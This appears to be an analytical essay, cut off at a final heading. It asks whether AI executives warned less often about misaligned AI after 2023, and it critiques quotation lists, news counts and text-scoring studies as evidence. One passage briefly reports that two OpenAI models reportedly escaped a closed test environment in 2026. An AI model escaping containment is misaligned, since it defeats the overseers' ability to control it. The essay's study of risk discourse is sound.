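Famous quotations can't show how often anyone spoke about the danger of misaligned AI, because people remember striking remarks and forget dull interviews. To estimate a rate, a researcher needs records of ordinary appearances, including those in which the executive said nothing alarming. Several such records exist for Altman.

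| Date | Setting | What Altman said about the danger | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | his blog | AI could wipe people out while pursuing another goal | yes |
| June 2015 | stage interview | AI will probably end the world | no cause named |
| 2016 | magazine profile | without a merger, people enslave AI or AI enslaves people | yes |
| December 2017 | his blog | two species that both want to dominate will clash | yes |
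| January 2019 | live podcast | parts of it are "scary" | borderline |
| February 2020 | conference | AI threatens cybersecurity | no |

The 2016 remark comes from a New Yorker profile, which Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes. Altman used "merger" to mean people joining with machines, for instance by uploading their brains. The local news site SFist (2016), summarizing the same profile, said that Altman could see an apocalypse caused by AI in the distant future. The next year, in *The Merge*, Altman called merging "probably our best-case scenario". He guessed that without a merger, humans might start up digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. He wanted the whole world to take this much more seriously.

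Altman sounded different by January 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen asked how he measured whether his work at OpenAI was well spent, "given the odd sort of event it's directed at preventing". Altman rejected the premise and said OpenAI was more about making a good event happen than about preventing a bad one (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*, 2019). The remark is borderline because he also said he wanted to make sure that AI was safe and that "we retain autonomy". He granted that parts of it were scary, then called the upside unbelievable.

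A year later, in Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman*, the interviewer brought up people in the Industrial Revolution who had feared that machines would take over and everyone would die. Altman replied, "We're still here," and went on to talk about jobs. Asked which AI risks most needed attention, he chose cybersecurity, on a longer timescale than the next couple of years. The conversation was long, but he didn't warn about misalignment in either answer.

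Read in order, these remarks suggest that Altman had softened by 2020, well before the supposed decline, but six remarks are too few to establish that. The early ones survive partly because they were so striking, and the last four each come from a different kind of setting. Two long interviews from 2021 would add to the denominator, but each had a particular focus. TED's *The race to build AI that benefits humanity with Sam Altman* (2021) opened a season of conversations about optimism, and in *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, Klein pressed him mainly on taxes, jobs and political power.

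Hassabis took a middle position in 2018. He considered both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme, Metz (2018) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. He thought the threat had not arrived, but that people should use the calm "to prepare for when things get serious in the decades to come". That acknowledges a danger without naming a cause, and one newspaper interview isn't enough to estimate how often he spoke of misaligned AI over seven years. A baseline for Amodei is even harder to establish, because he became a chief executive only after leaving OpenAI and co-founding Anthropic in 2021. It has to come mostly from what he said and wrote as a researcher, which drew far less press attention, so the lack of a famous quotation from those years is not evidence that he was silent.

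Musk kept warning, but even his remarks can be hard to classify. At a conference on AI risk in January 2017 he said, "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending." Metz presents the remark as part of Musk's campaign of warnings, and the audience knew his views. Taken literally, however, the sentence makes superintelligence the alternative to the end of civilisation, not its cause, so a coder who goes only by the words should not count it as misalignment talk.

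### The people who dismissed the danger

The leaders of large technology firms were already dismissing worries about AI. In the 2016 interview in which he called such worries "more hysterical", Zuckerberg said that machines would go on serving humans "unless we really mess something up", as Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* reported. He compared the worriers to someone in the 1800s fretting about plane crashes and said, in a passage that Lovely quotes, that nobody would have built a plane if people had put safety first. In 2017 he called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

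Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, similarly said at a forum in Texas that the idea of a "general AI overlord that subjugates us or kills us all" was nothing to worry about, according to Beebom's *Bezos Contradicts Gates, Musk*. The Bush Center's *The Big Disrupters* (2018) dates the forum to 20 April 2018.

What the two men said about AI risk changed little after ChatGPT. In December 2023 Bezos told a podcast host that AI tools were much more likely to save people than to destroy them. In April 2024 Zuckerberg said that nothing his company or others would be working on in the next year was "really in the ballpark" of existential risks, which doesn't rule out his worrying about them later.

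### How much the warnings varied within 2023

A yearly total also hides considerable change within 2023. Altman spoke of "lights out for all of us" at the start of the year. According to the Future of Life Institute, he wrote in his 2023 post *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were existential. In May he signed the extinction statement. By November he was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and that the world was heading towards its best state ever. Lovely reports that he also told a panel in San Francisco that month that current models were fine and needed no heavy regulation.

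In the remark about extinction, he denied the risk and didn't specify a cause. This doesn't contradict the statement he had signed, since a person can think an outcome unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it, but the emphasis is different. A baseline of January to May will show a steeper later fall than one covering all of 2023, and may lead a researcher to date the start of the fall to 2024 when part of it happened in 2023. Splitting 2023 into quarters would show that earlier part.

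Amodei's warnings in 2023 also included misuse. In July he told Congress that AI could make it possible to create bioweapons within two or three years, and his October p(doom) covered both misuse and misalignment. The narrow definition, which counts only misalignment, therefore excludes some of the 2023 warnings from the baseline and makes the later decline smaller.

Wrong dates can distort the results in a similar way when there are so few statements. The Future of Life Institute's list dates Hassabis's remark that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change to 2024, but the Guardian article it links to is from October 2023. Copying the list's date would move one warning from the peak year to the first year of the supposed decline.

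### A start-up investor's blog and a famous chief executive's speech

Altman's 2015 post had 174 responses, nearly all upvotes from anonymous visitors. He seems to have written it for people who already knew the subject. He first planned only a post about what to do, and added the one about why to be afraid after showing drafts to a few people. In 2023 he was speaking to senators and reporters, and a phrase from a question-and-answer session could become a Fortune headline.

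A count of statements gives Altman's 2015 blog post and his 2023 Senate testimony the same weight. That suits a study of what Altman was willing to say, but a study of what the public heard should weight statements by audience, which would make 2015 count for almost nothing and 2023 for far more than any earlier year. The two measures could easily lead to different conclusions about whether later warnings declined, so researchers have to choose one before they look at the results.

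The difference in fame also affects which remarks survive. Few people were recording Altman's every appearance in 2015, so many of his ordinary talks are probably lost. This lowers the early count of warnings, but it may raise the early rate of warnings per talk, since the talks most likely to be lost are the ones where he said nothing memorable.

Journalists kept reprinting old remarks after ChatGPT's release. Shin's article from June 2023 presented Altman as increasingly alarmed, yet it opened with his joke from 2015. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* put the same joke next to his remarks from 2023. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* describes the quotation circulating again without its context. The wording there includes "sort of", a hedge missing from the version Business Insider printed. A search of news articles by year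 would count this one remark repeatedly after ChatGPT. Each statement should therefore carry the date the speaker made it, not the date of a reprint.

### A spike, a return to normal or a real fall

The early record allows three readings of a drop after 2023. Executives' talk of misaligned AI may have spiked only that year, it may have returned to its long-standing level, or it may have fallen below the level of the founders' early warnings. The first reading is compatible with either of the others because it concerns only how unusual 2023 was.

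2023 was probably unusual. ChatGPT had made these executives famous, a Senate committee called Altman to testify, and the Center for AI Safety asked nearly every leading lab to sign a one-sentence statement. Shin's phrase "increasingly alarmed" also suggests that at least one journalist saw a rise at the time. But no yearly rate is available for 2019 to 2022, so nobody can say how large the spike was or whether it began before ChatGPT.

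The evidence on Altman best fits a return to an earlier level. His answers in 2019 and 2020 put the benefits first and acknowledged the danger only when someone else raised it, if at all. His November 2023 interview and his 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, are much closer to those answers than to his 2015 post. This comparison relies on a handful of texts, and a few more interviews from 2021 and 2022 could overturn the conclusion.

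A real fall below the founders' level is also possible. Legg in 2011 and Altman in 2015 explained how a machine might get rid of people in more detail than most of the 2023 warnings did. But much of Altman's change seems to have come before 2020, so it isn't evidence that he stopped after 2023. The early numbers would also be imprecise. If a researcher found ten appearances from 2015 and three contained a warning, the rate would be 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 11 to 60 per cent. A later rate of 20 per cent would be well within that interval.

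A study of the decline should therefore compare each executive's rate of warnings about misaligned AI after 2023 with their 2023 rate and their average for 2019 to 2022, and show the founders' earlier warnings separately. If the later rate is below the 2023 rate but not below the 2019 to 2022 average, the executive is warning less often than in an unusual year. Only a rate clearly below both would support the claim that the executive now warns less than before ChatGPT.

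## Using journalists' reports and quotation collections as evidence

People who say that AI executives stopped warning about misaligned AI seldom know what share of executives' remarks were warnings in any year. They usually cite news articles or lists of quotations. These can show where to look for a decline, but many of the articles are about something other than what executives said, and the lists leave out the ordinary remarks that must be counted to calculate that share.

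### Articles about influence, regulation and jobs

Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight*, from May 2024, is about influence and conduct, so it doesn't show that executives talked less about misaligned AI. Ilya Sutskever had just left OpenAI, in the same week that the company demonstrated a chatty voice assistant. Axios argued that accelerationists, who think AI's benefits are so great that slowing it down would be wrong, now controlled much of the industry's money and direction. It wrote that Sam Altman "can still sound like a doomer or an ethicist at times", but acted like an accelerationist. If anything, this is weak evidence that he had not stopped talking about the danger.

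Three months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) had described Altman as someone who "still warns we must be careful we don't destroy humanity", and cited his signature on the extinction statement. But he signed it in May 2023, so the signature isn't evidence of what he was saying in February 2024.

Techdirt's *2024*, a critic's review of that year, has a headline about "AI panic" flooding the zone and causing a backlash. Like most of the Axios article from May, it is about the movement of people who warn about AI. Both headlines could be right, because a movement can get heavy news coverage and still lose its fights. But anyone who used them to measure how much executives were warning would reach opposite conclusions about the same year.

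Support for regulation is also easy to confuse with talk of danger. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI*, called Altman's Senate testimony of May 2025 "far different" from his testimony two years earlier. The difference Goldman describes is mainly about policy. In 2023 Altman had proposed a federal agency to license and audit AI models, and in 2025 he wanted to make sure that ill-considered rules didn't slow American companies down. Goldman calls this a "change of heart about regulation". An executive could go through the same change while still believing that AI may escape human control. (The two hearings also had different subjects, so the testimonies need a closer comparison.)

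Axios' later report, *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (June 2026), described executives softening their warnings about jobs, not about misalignment. It reported that Altman said he and his colleagues had been "pretty wrong" about AI's effect on white-collar work, and that Amodei, who had warned of a white-collar bloodbath, now said cheaper AI could create new demand for workers. By September, both men were issuing new warnings about loss of control.

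### Garrison Lovely's collection of quotations

Lovely's collection is more useful than these articles because it quotes the executives directly, often with the question they were answering. He compiled it for his December 2024 essay on whether the big technology firms were behind the talk of AI doom. If they were, their leaders should have been among the most vocal about the danger, but Lovely found that most of them dismissed it. He focused on these leaders because he thought the press had underreported their views. He said he might later add more from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose views journalists had covered more fully.

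That was a sensible choice for his question, but it leaves the collection with the least material on the people who matter most here. It has no entry for Demis Hassabis, and its Altman statements come from 2015, 2023 and 2024, with none from 2016 to 2022, the years needed for a baseline. Lovely also invited readers to send him anything he had missed, and people are more likely to send in a surprising remark than a typical one. He credits others with finding the November 2024 exchange in which Amodei said he had never liked the term p(doom).

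The collection does contain good evidence that Altman's tone had changed by the end of 2024. In December a Fox News interviewer asked him about AI making its own decisions and telling humans they were no longer in charge. Altman replied, "It doesn't seem to me to be where things are heading." The interviewer then asked what would happen if the tool decided to take over. He said the internet and society were already smarter than any one person, and that people knew how to deal with such things as long as power was spread reasonably evenly. (The transcript says he wants a level playing field "where one person or one company has vastly more power", presumably omitting a "no".) A coder would record this as a prompted statement about misalignment that minimises the danger.

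At a New York Times event the same month, he said that many of the safety concerns that OpenAI and others had expressed don't arise at the moment AGI arrives. He expected a long stretch between AGI and superintelligence. This postpones the danger but doesn't deny it. Counting both December remarks simply as "mentions of risk" would obscure how much they differ from each other and from his 2015 blog post.

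Lovely concluded that Altman had begun "downplaying the idea of AI-driven extinction". The quotations support that conclusion for the occasions they come from, but they can't show how common such answers were, because nobody knows how many interviews Altman gave in 2024 or what he said in the rest. The three texts from that year could be typical or the three mildest. Dividing the number of warnings in the collection by the number of quotations would only reflect which quotations Lovely chose to include.

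### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) assesses how openly AI companies and their leaders discuss extreme risks. In the November 2025 edition, the Institute wrote that Anthropic and its leaders communicate such risks "regularly", OpenAI and its leaders "sometimes", and Meta and its leaders "rarely". These verdicts sound like rates, but the Institute bases them on quotations and signatures listed under each company and doesn't say how many interviews or speeches it drew them from.

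The verdicts also cover much more than misalignment. The November edition supports its verdict of "regularly" for Anthropic with four quotations or groups of quotations from Amodei. One is about entry-level jobs, another is about bioweapons, and a third calls for more urgency after a summit in Paris. Only the last, which mentions both misuse and "AI autonomy", could count as misalignment talk. These quotations don't establish that Amodei regularly warned about misalignment, though he may well have.

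The Institute described Altman's recent tone as "notably more optimistic" in its July edition, but as "slightly more optimistic" when it recapped the summer findings in November. Without a count or a scale, readers can't tell which adverb is right. As evidence of the more optimistic tone, the Institute cited in both editions his statement to Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", which is again a view about regulation. It added better evidence in November by contrasting "lights out for all of us" with his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he wrote that living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable".

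The same entry quotes an OpenAI update from that month, in which the company wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them". So OpenAI was writing plainly about misalignment while its chief executive's tone was supposedly softening. The update belongs in a separate count from the chief executive's statements, since it is a company text and the question is about what executives themselves said.

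Old material can also hide a decline. The Institute still lists signatures on the May 2023 extinction statement under several companies, so an executive who had said nothing since would still have an entry in 2025. Besides the one on Hassabis's climate comparison, some other date labels are wrong. Sundar Pichai's remark at the Paris summit of February 2025 is labelled 2024, and Musk's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI "goes bad" is labelled 2025, although the linked article is from October 2024. Anyone who uses the indicator as a dataset needs to check every date against the original.

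Agreement between the Institute and Lovely about Altman is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they rely on some of the same quotations. Both use his 2015 blog post, his 2015 joke about the end of the world, and his "lights out" remark. They can also leave different impressions by choosing different passages from the same source. Both quote Mark Zuckerberg's April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Lovely chose the passage in which Zuckerberg played down existential risks for the coming year. The Institute chose one in which he said he stays up at night worrying about misuse, specifically "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI".

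### How news selection can create a decline

In an invented example, executives make 1,000 remarks about AI in each of two periods, and 10 per cent of the remarks in each period concern misalignment. In the first period, journalists report 60 per cent of the misalignment remarks and 20 per cent of the others. In the second, misalignment is no longer novel, and they report 20 per cent of both.

| | Remarks made in each period | Reported, first period | Reported, second period |
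|---|---|---|---|
| About misalignment | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| About anything else | 900 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 200 |
| Misalignment share | 10% | 25% | 10% |

A newspaper reader would see the share of misalignment talk fall from 25 to 10 per cent. The reader would be right about the second period but wrong to think that executives had talked about misalignment more in the first.

The size of the distortion depends on how much more likely journalists are to report a misalignment remark than any other. If that ratio is k, then

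odds in the news = k × odds in what executives said

where the odds are the misalignment share divided by the share of everything else. In the first period k is 3 and the true odds are 1 to 9, so the odds in the news are 1 to 3, which is a share of 25 per cent. In the second period k is 1 and the news matches reality.

Selection can also hide a real decline. If executives cut their misalignment talk from 10 to 5 per cent while k rose from 3 to about 6.3, the share of misalignment talk in the news would stay at 25 per cent.

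A researcher could estimate k, the rate at which journalists report misalignment remarks divided by the rate for other remarks, by checking which remarks in complete recordings from each year appeared in news stories. If journalists reported 12 of 20 misalignment remarks and 36 of 180 others, k would be 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The researcher could then correct that year's news figures, though the correction would be rough with so few remarks. I think k probably fell after 2023, once extinction warnings were no longer new. If it did, news archives will exaggerate any decline in misalignment talk.

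In September 2026, by contrast, public attention to AI risk rose. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among millions of people who had just discovered that AI researchers discuss such odds. It also noted that influential figures had been expressing similar views for years. Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly".

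Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's protest as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the leading labs since 2023. Two months before the protest, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a closed test environment. More than 1,100 people at the leading labs then signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" the technology.

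Neither Coxon nor Hubinger is an AI executive in the sense used here, so the number of news stories about AI and extinction would probably have jumped that week even if every executive had kept quiet. Altman and Amodei did issue new warnings that month, but a count of stories would mix those warnings with the reaction to Coxon and reprints of older estimates.

### The editing of Sundar Pichai's remark

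Editing can change what a remark seems to be about. In the *60 Minutes* exchange of April 2023, a voice-over by the interviewer, Scott Pelley, narrowed Pichai's line about humanity losing control to disinformation and fake images. Lovely couldn't tell whether Pelley was summarising what Pichai said next or guessing at his meaning. Lovely also found it odd that Pichai would expect AI to become far more capable than any earlier technology, yet see disinformation as the biggest downside.

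Pichai's sentence is misalignment talk on its own, but the voice-over turns it into a remark about misuse, since it is people who spread fake images. His own words favour misalignment, but the edit may have removed others that would have shown which he meant. It is best to treat the remark as ambiguous and calculate the rate twice, counting it once as misalignment talk and once as misuse.

The exchange appeared in "Overtime", a paywalled section of extra material, and is missing from CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the transcript of the main broadcast. In that transcript, Pelley asks about disinformation directly and Pichai answers that AI will make the problem much bigger, which makes it more plausible that the voice-over reflected something he said. The narration also paraphrases him as saying that AI will be "as good or as evil as human nature allows". Later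 he brings up "alignment" himself, meaning the problem of developing AI that fits human values, and says engineers shouldn't settle it alone.

A researcher who had only the main transcript would find a mild comment about alignment, while one who had only the "Overtime" exchange would find what sounds like one of the starkest warnings that year from the head of a large technology firm. Press coverage favoured a different remark. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, reported Pichai's comparison of AI with fire and electricity under a headline adding that he had "been saying the same thing for years", so a remark can make a headline without being new.

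### How much of the news was about AI risk

Several research teams have measured news coverage of AI risk and found that it grew after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used *frame semantics*, a method that sorts words by the kind of situation they bring to mind, such as a warning or being at risk. It found that the share of AI articles containing some language of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and that the "warning" category's share roughly tripled. A Hertie School summary of a study by Gilardi and colleagues also describes a surge of AI news in 2023 and reports that 46 per cent of articles about generative AI were negative.

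Most of this coverage had little to do with AI escaping human control. Words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe" count as danger language, so an article about unreliable medical software could be counted. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* examined news stories from 27 countries and found that over half dealt with societal risks. Existential threats appeared in no more than 9 per cent of the articles from any region.

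In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched Swedish opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Of these, 31 argued about short-term risks such as bias, 11 argued about long-term or existential risks, and 32 made no central argument about risk. People from industry wrote 15 of the pieces on their own, and only one of those concerned long-term risk. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces. Without those four, the long-term share would drop from 15 to 10 per cent, so if that one person had stopped writing, it could have looked as though interest had fallen nationally.

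These figures describe the rise in coverage much better than any later fall. The Swedish search ends in October 2023, and *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* has no trend over time. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, assembled 371,312 newspaper articles running to June 2024, late enough to show the start of a decline. But their chart of topics over time uses only Twitter posts, which end on 20 April 2023, before the extinction statement. Their newspaper topic on existential risk also places "doomsday" close to "autonomous weapons", so it probably mixes fears of runaway AI with campaigns against such weapons.

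Even a complete series of news reports would measure journalists' interest rather than executives' speech. Bruinsma and colleagues cite earlier research finding that coverage of generative AI spiked around major breakthroughs and policy debates. A product launch could lower the share of AI news that is about danger even if executives kept saying the same things. The series would still help estimate what the public heard, or identify months in which to look for missing interviews.

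### What journalists notice that counts miss

A journalist in the room can report how a remark came across. Jensen Huang's comment about "doomsday A.I.s" was hard to code because his words didn't make his attitude clear. In the passage that Lovely reproduces, Stephen Witt writes that Huang mimed pressing the buttons in the air and that the room grew very quiet. The miming could suggest that he was joking, and the silence that the audience took him seriously. Neither detail settles how to code the remark, but a coder who watched the recording would have more evidence than one who read only a transcript.

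Journalists also notice when an executive avoids the subject. In June 2023 an interviewer on *Good Morning America* asked Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about extinction by AI. According to Lovely, Cook called for regulation and didn't address the question. A count of statements about extinction would omit this exchange, although refusing to answer a direct question is more informative than not being asked. A study could record such refusals separately. When Amodei began to object to being asked for his p(doom) in November 2024, the interviewer interrupted, "You've learned your lesson on this one." The interviewer was guessing at why Amodei was being careful, but noticed the change immediately.

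Reporters sometimes preserve texts that companies want removed. In May 2023 the software company Humanloop published a summary of a conversation with Altman, in which he called for regulation of future models but said it would be a big mistake to regulate or ban existing ones. Humanloop later replaced the post with a notice that it had been taken down at OpenAI's request. Lovely found the original in an archive. A researcher who gathered only what was still online would miss it, and if such removals were common, the remaining record would underrepresent the statements that companies wanted removed.

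Finally, journalists can ask insiders what executives say in private. Around the end of 2023, Lovely asked an employee of a leading AI company whether the founders took existential risk seriously. The employee, who had discussed it with "basically everyone relevant", replied, "Usually it's quite a genuine concern." This is one anonymous source describing other people's beliefs, and a private conversation can't be counted as a public warning. But it is a reason not to treat a fall in public warnings as proof that executives had stopped worrying.

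## Counting words in company and executive writing

News archives show what journalists chose to report. Counting words in the articles and essays that companies and executives publish themselves avoids that selection. Two studies come close to such a count. Wilfley and colleagues counted words on OpenAI's website, and Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, scored long texts by technology leaders for their faith in technology. Neither study measured whether AI executives stopped warning about misaligned AI, though either could be mistaken for evidence that they did.

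### The word "alignment" on OpenAI's website

Wilfley and colleagues collected 424 articles from the News and Research sections of OpenAI's website, covering December 2015 to July 2025. They mainly studied the language of ethics, and found a form of the word "ethics" in only 16 articles. To track related ideas too, they grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" all count as "safe". They left out footnotes, references and acknowledgements, then counted mentions of each concept by year.

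The last column of this table divides their count for "alignment" by their count for "safe".

| Year | "alignment" | "safe" | "risk" | "alignment" per "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 121 | 19 | 0.04 |
| 2020 | 4 | 27 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 2021 | 4 | 24 | 12 | 0.17 |
| 2022 | 57 | 64 | 45 | 0.89 |
| 2023 | 37 | 384 | 203 | 0.10 |
| 2024 | 40 | 687 | 386 | 0.06 |
| 2025 (to July) | 18 | 322 | 199 | 0.06 |

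In 2022, OpenAI's articles mentioned "alignment" about nine times for every ten mentions of "safe". In 2023, they mentioned it about once. The ratio of "alignment" to "risk" fell similarly, from 1.27 in 2022 to 0.18, 0.10 and 0.09 in the next three years.

The ratio fell by almost nine-tenths between 2022 and 2023, too early to match the supposed decline in executives' warnings after 2023. If the ratio tracked those warnings, it should have been high in 2023, the year of the extinction statement.

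Most of that fall came from increased use of the word "safe". Mentions of "safe" grew sixfold while mentions of "alignment" fell by a factor of about 1.5, so the ratio shrank by a factor of 9.2 (6.0 × 1.54). Even if "alignment" had stayed at 57 mentions, the ratio would have dropped to 0.15, its 2020 level.

2022 is also the peak of the series, and the ratio in 2019 was lower than in 2024. (The 2019 figure is odd in its own way, since OpenAI's articles were discussing Safety Gym, a testing platform whose name alone adds to the count for "safe".)

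From 2023 to 2024, the most relevant period, the ratio fell by 40 per cent because mentions of "safe" rose by 79 per cent while mentions of "alignment" rose only slightly. To keep the 2023 ratio, OpenAI's 2024 articles would have needed about 66 mentions of "alignment" instead of 40. One or two long posts about alignment research could have added the other 26, so the fall is weak evidence of any change in emphasis. The ratio barely changed after 2024.

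### Text volume, product safety and the company's voice

Wilfley and colleagues give no yearly totals of articles or words, so their counts can't be turned into rates. Without rates, even the direction of change is uncertain. OpenAI's articles mentioned "alignment" 8 per cent more times in 2024 than in 2023, but the word became rarer per page if OpenAI published over 8 per cent more text in 2024. Dividing by the count of "safe" doesn't solve the problem, because the use of "safe" changed for separate reasons. The researchers say they have released their code, and yearly word totals would be the first thing to add to it.

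The 2025 figures cover only seven months. Eighteen mentions in that time is a pace of about 31 a year, below the 40 in 2024, but a single research post in the autumn could close that gap. The missing months affect the ratio less, because both words are counted over the same period.

Words also change their meaning. Wilfley and colleagues counted "policy" 143 times in 2017 and 122 times in 2024. The 2017 articles mostly used the word in its machine-learning sense, for the rule by which a program chooses its next action. By 2024 it was appearing in phrases such as "usage policy" and "policy proposals", so the similar counts don't show a steady interest in government.

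"Safe" has the same problem. Between 2020 and 2022 it appeared in phrases such as "safety bounty" and "safety incident", and by 2025 in "safety check" and "safety testing". One of the 2024 articles is about protecting children. Articles about child safety or product testing may have nothing to do with an AI system acting against human intentions. After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had a widely used product to write about, which probably explains much of the rapid growth in "safe". The ratio could therefore fall because OpenAI wrote more about product safety, even if it wrote as much about misalignment as before.

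The number of news articles tagged "Safety" on OpenAI's website fell slightly from 2023 to 2024, while mentions of "safe" rose by 79 per cent. OpenAI gave the tag to 2 articles from 2022, 13 from 2023, 10 from 2024 and 11 from the first half of 2025. Tags can also change after publication. OpenAI first filed *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman's post of February 2023, under "Safety & Alignment" and later under "Safety" alone, so a count of today's tags would miss the alignment label that readers saw at the time.

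That post is unusual because it is an executive's own statement. Most of a company's website is product news, research summaries and announcements of appointments, which are weak evidence of what its chief executive says in public. The count leaves out Altman's interviews, testimony and personal blog, and it covers only OpenAI, so it can't be used to assess Amodei, Hassabis or Musk. Some of OpenAI's writing may also have moved elsewhere. Wilfley and colleagues also examined the company's research papers, where "alignment" became a technical focus only recently.

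The articles from 2022 to July 2025 contain 152 mentions of "alignment". One person could read them all in a day or two and separate warnings that an AI system may act against human intentions from names of training methods. It would also be useful to record who signed each article. The results would still describe only OpenAI's website, but they would be about misalignment.

### Fourteen texts and a score for faith in technology

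Pérez-Urbina studied executives' own writing. The "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" in the paper's title is excessive trust in technology's power to solve complex social problems. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 powerful people in AI, kept the seven who had written the most about its effects on society, and chose two texts by each. Eligible texts were blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words, published since 2017.

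| Author | Position | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | AI executive | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| Dario Amodei | AI executive | November 2023 | October 2024 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | AI executive | September 2023 | January 2024 |
| Sundar Pichai | head of a large technology firm | January 2020 | February 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen | investor | June 2023 | October 2023 |
| Vinod Khosla | investor | September 2017 | September 2024 |
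| Hemant Taneja | investor | March 2018 | January 2022 |

Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences with codes and turned the codes into a score:

adherence = PRO − ANTI

PRO is the weighted number of sentences per 1,000 words that express or protect faith in technology, and ANTI is the same measure for sentences that question it. Each code, or type of sentence, has a weight of 1 or 2. Suppose a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the engine of progress (weight 2) and four that put efficiency first (weight 1). That is three and two per 1,000 words, so they add 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points to PRO. If the author's replies to critics add 2 more points to PRO and ANTI is 5, the score is PRO minus ANTI, or 10 − 5 = 5, which is moderately in favour of the doctrine.

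Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Pérez-Urbina describes this as part of a general increase in such language after ChatGPT's release, alongside growing polarisation, since the most critical texts also date from late 2023 onwards.

Five rises out of seven is not much evidence of a trend. A sign test assumes that each author's score is equally likely to go up or down, which gives 2⁷ = 128 equally likely patterns. Five rises can occur in 21 ways, six in 7 ways and seven in one way, so the chance of five or more is 29/128, or about 0.23. That applies if the researcher was looking only for a rise. Allowing for an equally lopsided fall doubles the chance to about 0.45.

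Most of the pairs also have the wrong dates to test whether warnings fell after 2023. Altman wrote both of his texts in 2024, two months apart, and Andreessen wrote both of his in 2023. Taneja's two texts predate ChatGPT. Pichai's and Khosla's earlier texts also predate it, so their scores could have risen before 2023, after it, or both. Only Amodei's and Suleyman's pairs compare 2023 with a later year, and Amodei's score rose while Suleyman's fell.

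Even those two comparisons are shaky. Amodei's earlier text is his prepared remarks for the AI Safety Summit in Britain, about Anthropic's rules for adding safeguards as its models become more capable. The later one, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is an essay about the good that AI could do. Readers would expect more caution in the remarks whether or not his views had changed. Pérez-Urbina classes the essay as a more careful kind of optimism, which leaves room for risks and for remedies other than technology. Suleyman's texts are a book chapter on how AI works and a magazine article on containing it, only four months apart.

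The method made such mismatches more likely because, when an author had several eligible texts, Pérez-Urbina preferred two of different types, such as a blog post and an opinion article. This gives a broader picture of each author, but measuring change calls for texts of the same type. Pérez-Urbina warns that even texts written close together may differ because of their audience, purpose or venue, without any change in the author's convictions.

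Another finding is weaker than it sounds. Four of the five texts that were most dismissive of concerns about AI appeared after ChatGPT's release, but so did 10 of the 14 texts in the collection. Five texts drawn at random from the 14 would include at least four of the later ones 55 per cent of the time.

The bigger difficulty is that the score measures something other than misalignment talk. A sentence that acknowledges a risk adds 1 point to ANTI, whether the risk is rogue AI, lost jobs or biased software. A sentence that proposes a technical remedy adds 2 points to PRO, and one that proposes a non-technical remedy adds 2 to ANTI. Now take two invented essays of 1,000 words each:

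- In one, the author warns once that AI may escape human control and calls once for better alignment techniques. These two sentences move the score by 2 − 1 = +1.
- In the other, the author warns once about unemployment and calls once for a new law. These move it by −1 − 2 = −3.

So a warning about misalignment, followed by the remedy that most alignment researchers would suggest, raises the score for faith in technology. An executive who stopped writing about misalignment and wrote about unemployment instead would seem to have become more critical of technology. A high score is also weak evidence that an author is silent about risk. Of the 14 texts, all but Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* acknowledge some risk, and in those 13 the author goes on to manage, justify or resolve it in a way that favours technology.

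Pérez-Urbina also left out speech unless it was published as a blog post or opinion article. Hassabis and Musk, who mostly speak or post short messages, had no eligible texts. The same rule excludes Altman's "lights out" answer and Amodei's p(doom) estimate of October 2023. Many of the 2023 warnings people remember came from interviews and hearings, so a study of essays could miss both the peak and any decline from it.

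An absence from one text or letter is also not a reliable sign of an executive's position. Pérez-Urbina takes the absence of 18 of the 19 from the 2023 pause letter as a sign that they disagreed with the talk of safety at the time. But five of those 18, including Altman and Amodei, signed the extinction statement two months later.

### Risk language in companies' annual reports

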